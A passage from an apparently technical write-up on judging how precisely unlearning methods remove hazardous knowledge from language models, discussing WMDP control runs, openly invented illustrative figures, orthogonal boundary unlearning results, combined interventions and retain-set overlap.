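The planted runs test the unlearning methods, not WMDP. If the unlearned copies differ greatly from the copies that never learned about the virus, the methods are too imprecise, and the researchers should stop there.

The figures below are invented. They show the percentage of correct answers in two possible outcomes, at a strength chosen to keep the hazard score well above the 25% expected from guessing.

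| | Before | Supports the claim | Defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP after removal | 64 | 40 | 40 |
| Open-ended hazardous questions after removal | 50 | 15 | 45 |
| WMDP with facts supplied, after removal | 90 | 87 | 55 |
| Nearby harmless biology after removal | 70 | 66 | 52 |
| WMDP after the sham | 64 | 62 | 45 |
| Nearby harmless biology after general damage | 70 | 60 | 60 |
| WMDP after general damage | 64 | 59 | 44 |

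The WMDP score falls by 24 points in both outcomes. In the supporting outcome, the model can no longer answer the open-ended questions but can still use facts that the researchers supply, and the sham has almost no effect. General damage lowers the WMDP score by 5 points for every 10 points it takes off the nearby-biology score, so k is 0.5. The removal run lowered the nearby-biology score by 4 points, so general damage accounts for about 2 of the 24 points. If the general-damage run also removed some hazardous knowledge by accident, k is too high, and this calculation overstates how much of the drop came from general damage.

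In the other outcome, the model still answers the open-ended questions but fails even when given the facts. The sham alone lowers the score by 19 points. General damage gives a k of 2, so the 18-point loss in nearby biology is more than enough to explain the whole drop. WMDP would then mostly measure general damage.

If the model failed every open-ended, reverse and indirect question but still scored 64% on WMDP, that would defeat the claim even more directly, because the test would not depend on the knowledge it is supposed to measure.

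The researchers should also plot the WMDP score against the open-ended score for every removal run. If the WMDP score depends only on hazardous knowledge, the runs should lie on roughly one curve, whichever method produced them. Suppose RMU and NPO both bring the open-ended score to 15%, but the WMDP score is 30% after RMU and 50% after NPO. Then something besides hazardous knowledge must differ between the methods and affect at least one of the scores.

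Even the best outcome would support only the narrower claim that, when a model can read the questions, changes in its score come mainly from changes in its hazardous knowledge.

### How precise the newer methods are

Ronchetti published orthogonal boundary unlearning in October 2026. As described earlier, it confines weight changes to directions that harmless questions from the same field hardly use. A setting τ controls how much of the variation in the harmless activations it protects. On most of the models he tested, the hazard score barely moved. It fell furthest on Granite, a 3-billion-parameter model from IBM:

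| Granite | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.4 | 52.4 | 99.6 |
| Gradient version, τ = 0.95 | 28.1 | 32.3 | 99.8 |
| Gradient version, τ = 0.99 | 33.3 | 43.3 | 99.6 |
| One-step version, τ = 0.90 | 28.7 | 35.0 | 99.4 |
| One-step version, τ = 0.99 | 36.0 | 47.9 | 99.6 |

The last column, which Ronchetti calls accuracy, measures how often the model complied with a request instead of refusing. It doesn't measure whether the answers were good, so it can stay above 99%, which looks like near-perfect precision, while MMLU falls by 20 points.

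With the gradient version at τ = 0.95, Granite lost 77% of its margin over guessing on WMDP and 73% of its margin on MMLU. At τ = 0.99, it lost 38% and 33%. Protecting more of the harmless activations made the update weaker but hardly more selective. Ronchetti notes that the MMLU score also fell in every configuration with a large drop in the WMDP score.

The method did better at changing how a model responds to requests. On Qwen3.5-4B, it cut compliance with direct hazardous requests from 17.9% to 1.5%, while the same training without the protected directions cut it to 4.2%. This comparison is a good control because it separates the effect of the protection from that of the training. But when a harmless question and answer came before the request, compliance was 15.8% with the protection and zero without it. Ronchetti suggests that the unprotected training had disrupted the model's processing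 of the harmless example.

He also reports that the protected model did not regain hazardous knowledge in 100 steps of further training, while the unprotected one recovered half of what it had lost within 30. But the protected model had lost only 1.2 points on WMDP, or about 23 questions out of 1,987, which is too little to show much about recovery.

Other precise-looking results from 2026 involve narrower targets. JensUn++, the method introduced with SUITE, made the small Llama model fail all the Challenger questions in every format, while the model's average on the retained questions fell from 51.1% to 50.5%. This is impressive, but it covers only 25 facts about one event, and the training data included questions close to the boundary. The work on mathematical reasoning updated only selected weights. Retained scores changed by less than one point over three runs, but the target score fell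 by only 3.6 points, from about 30%.

### When several interventions are combined

Developers rarely release a model straight after unlearning, and may also edit facts or compress the weights to save memory. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) tested 417 combinations of editing, unlearning and compression, mostly on Llama 3 8B, and found that the order of the interventions could greatly change the outcome.

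When gradient difference was combined with fine-tuning edits, the edits' success rate differed by 67 percentage points depending on which was applied first. With RMU instead of gradient difference, it differed by 1 point. Such effects may not show up in MMLU scores. When MEMIT edits were combined with removing a quarter of the weights, the order changed edit success by 24 points but barely changed the MMLU score.

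Kolbeinsson and colleagues also found that unlearning generally worked better before compression than after it. But even that order may be unsafe, because *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail under 4-bit compression, which stores each weight as one of only 16 values. Rounding this coarse might erase a small change to a weight. Evidence that an update was precise therefore applies only to the version tested, and a compressed copy needs its own tests.

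### If no update is fully surgical

Even if every known method damages something, researchers can still isolate the effect of hazardous knowledge as long as they can put a limit on the effect of the method's faults. The bound on what the lost knowledge explains provides that limit, and a useful way to report it is to give the value of k that would overturn the conclusion.

That value was 32.5 for the original Zephyr run. For Granite at τ = 0.95, it is only 0.51, because the hazard score fell by 10.3 points and MMLU by 20.1. A hazard test could easily depend on general ability that much, so we can't use the Granite result to determine what WMDP measures. The bound covers only damage that the general test detects, so the design also includes a version with the facts supplied, to check for disturbances that affect hazard questions alone.

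### If the retain set resembles the general test

A steady general score may not show that an intervention was precise, because developers can train the model to keep that score. This happened when TruthfulQA served as both the retain set and the test. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* reports that after NPO, the small Llama model's score rose from 27.7% to 76.5% on retained questions it had trained on, but fell from 36.0% to 20.8% on new questions at the same distance from the target.

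A retain set of Wikipedia text can also overlap with the general test, though less obviously. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) follows Li and colleagues in using Wikitext as the retain set and MMLU as the general test. Training on Wikipedia articles doesn't teach a model the answers to particular MMLU questions, but the articles cover many of the same subjects. Researchers can keep whole subjects out of the retain set and report scores on them separately, as SUITE does with its five most distant groups of topics.

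Researchers could also train a copy of the model on the retain set alone, with no forgetting. If that raised the general score from 58% to 61%, a score of 58% after unlearning would hide a loss of about 3 points, and the bound should use 3 rather than zero.
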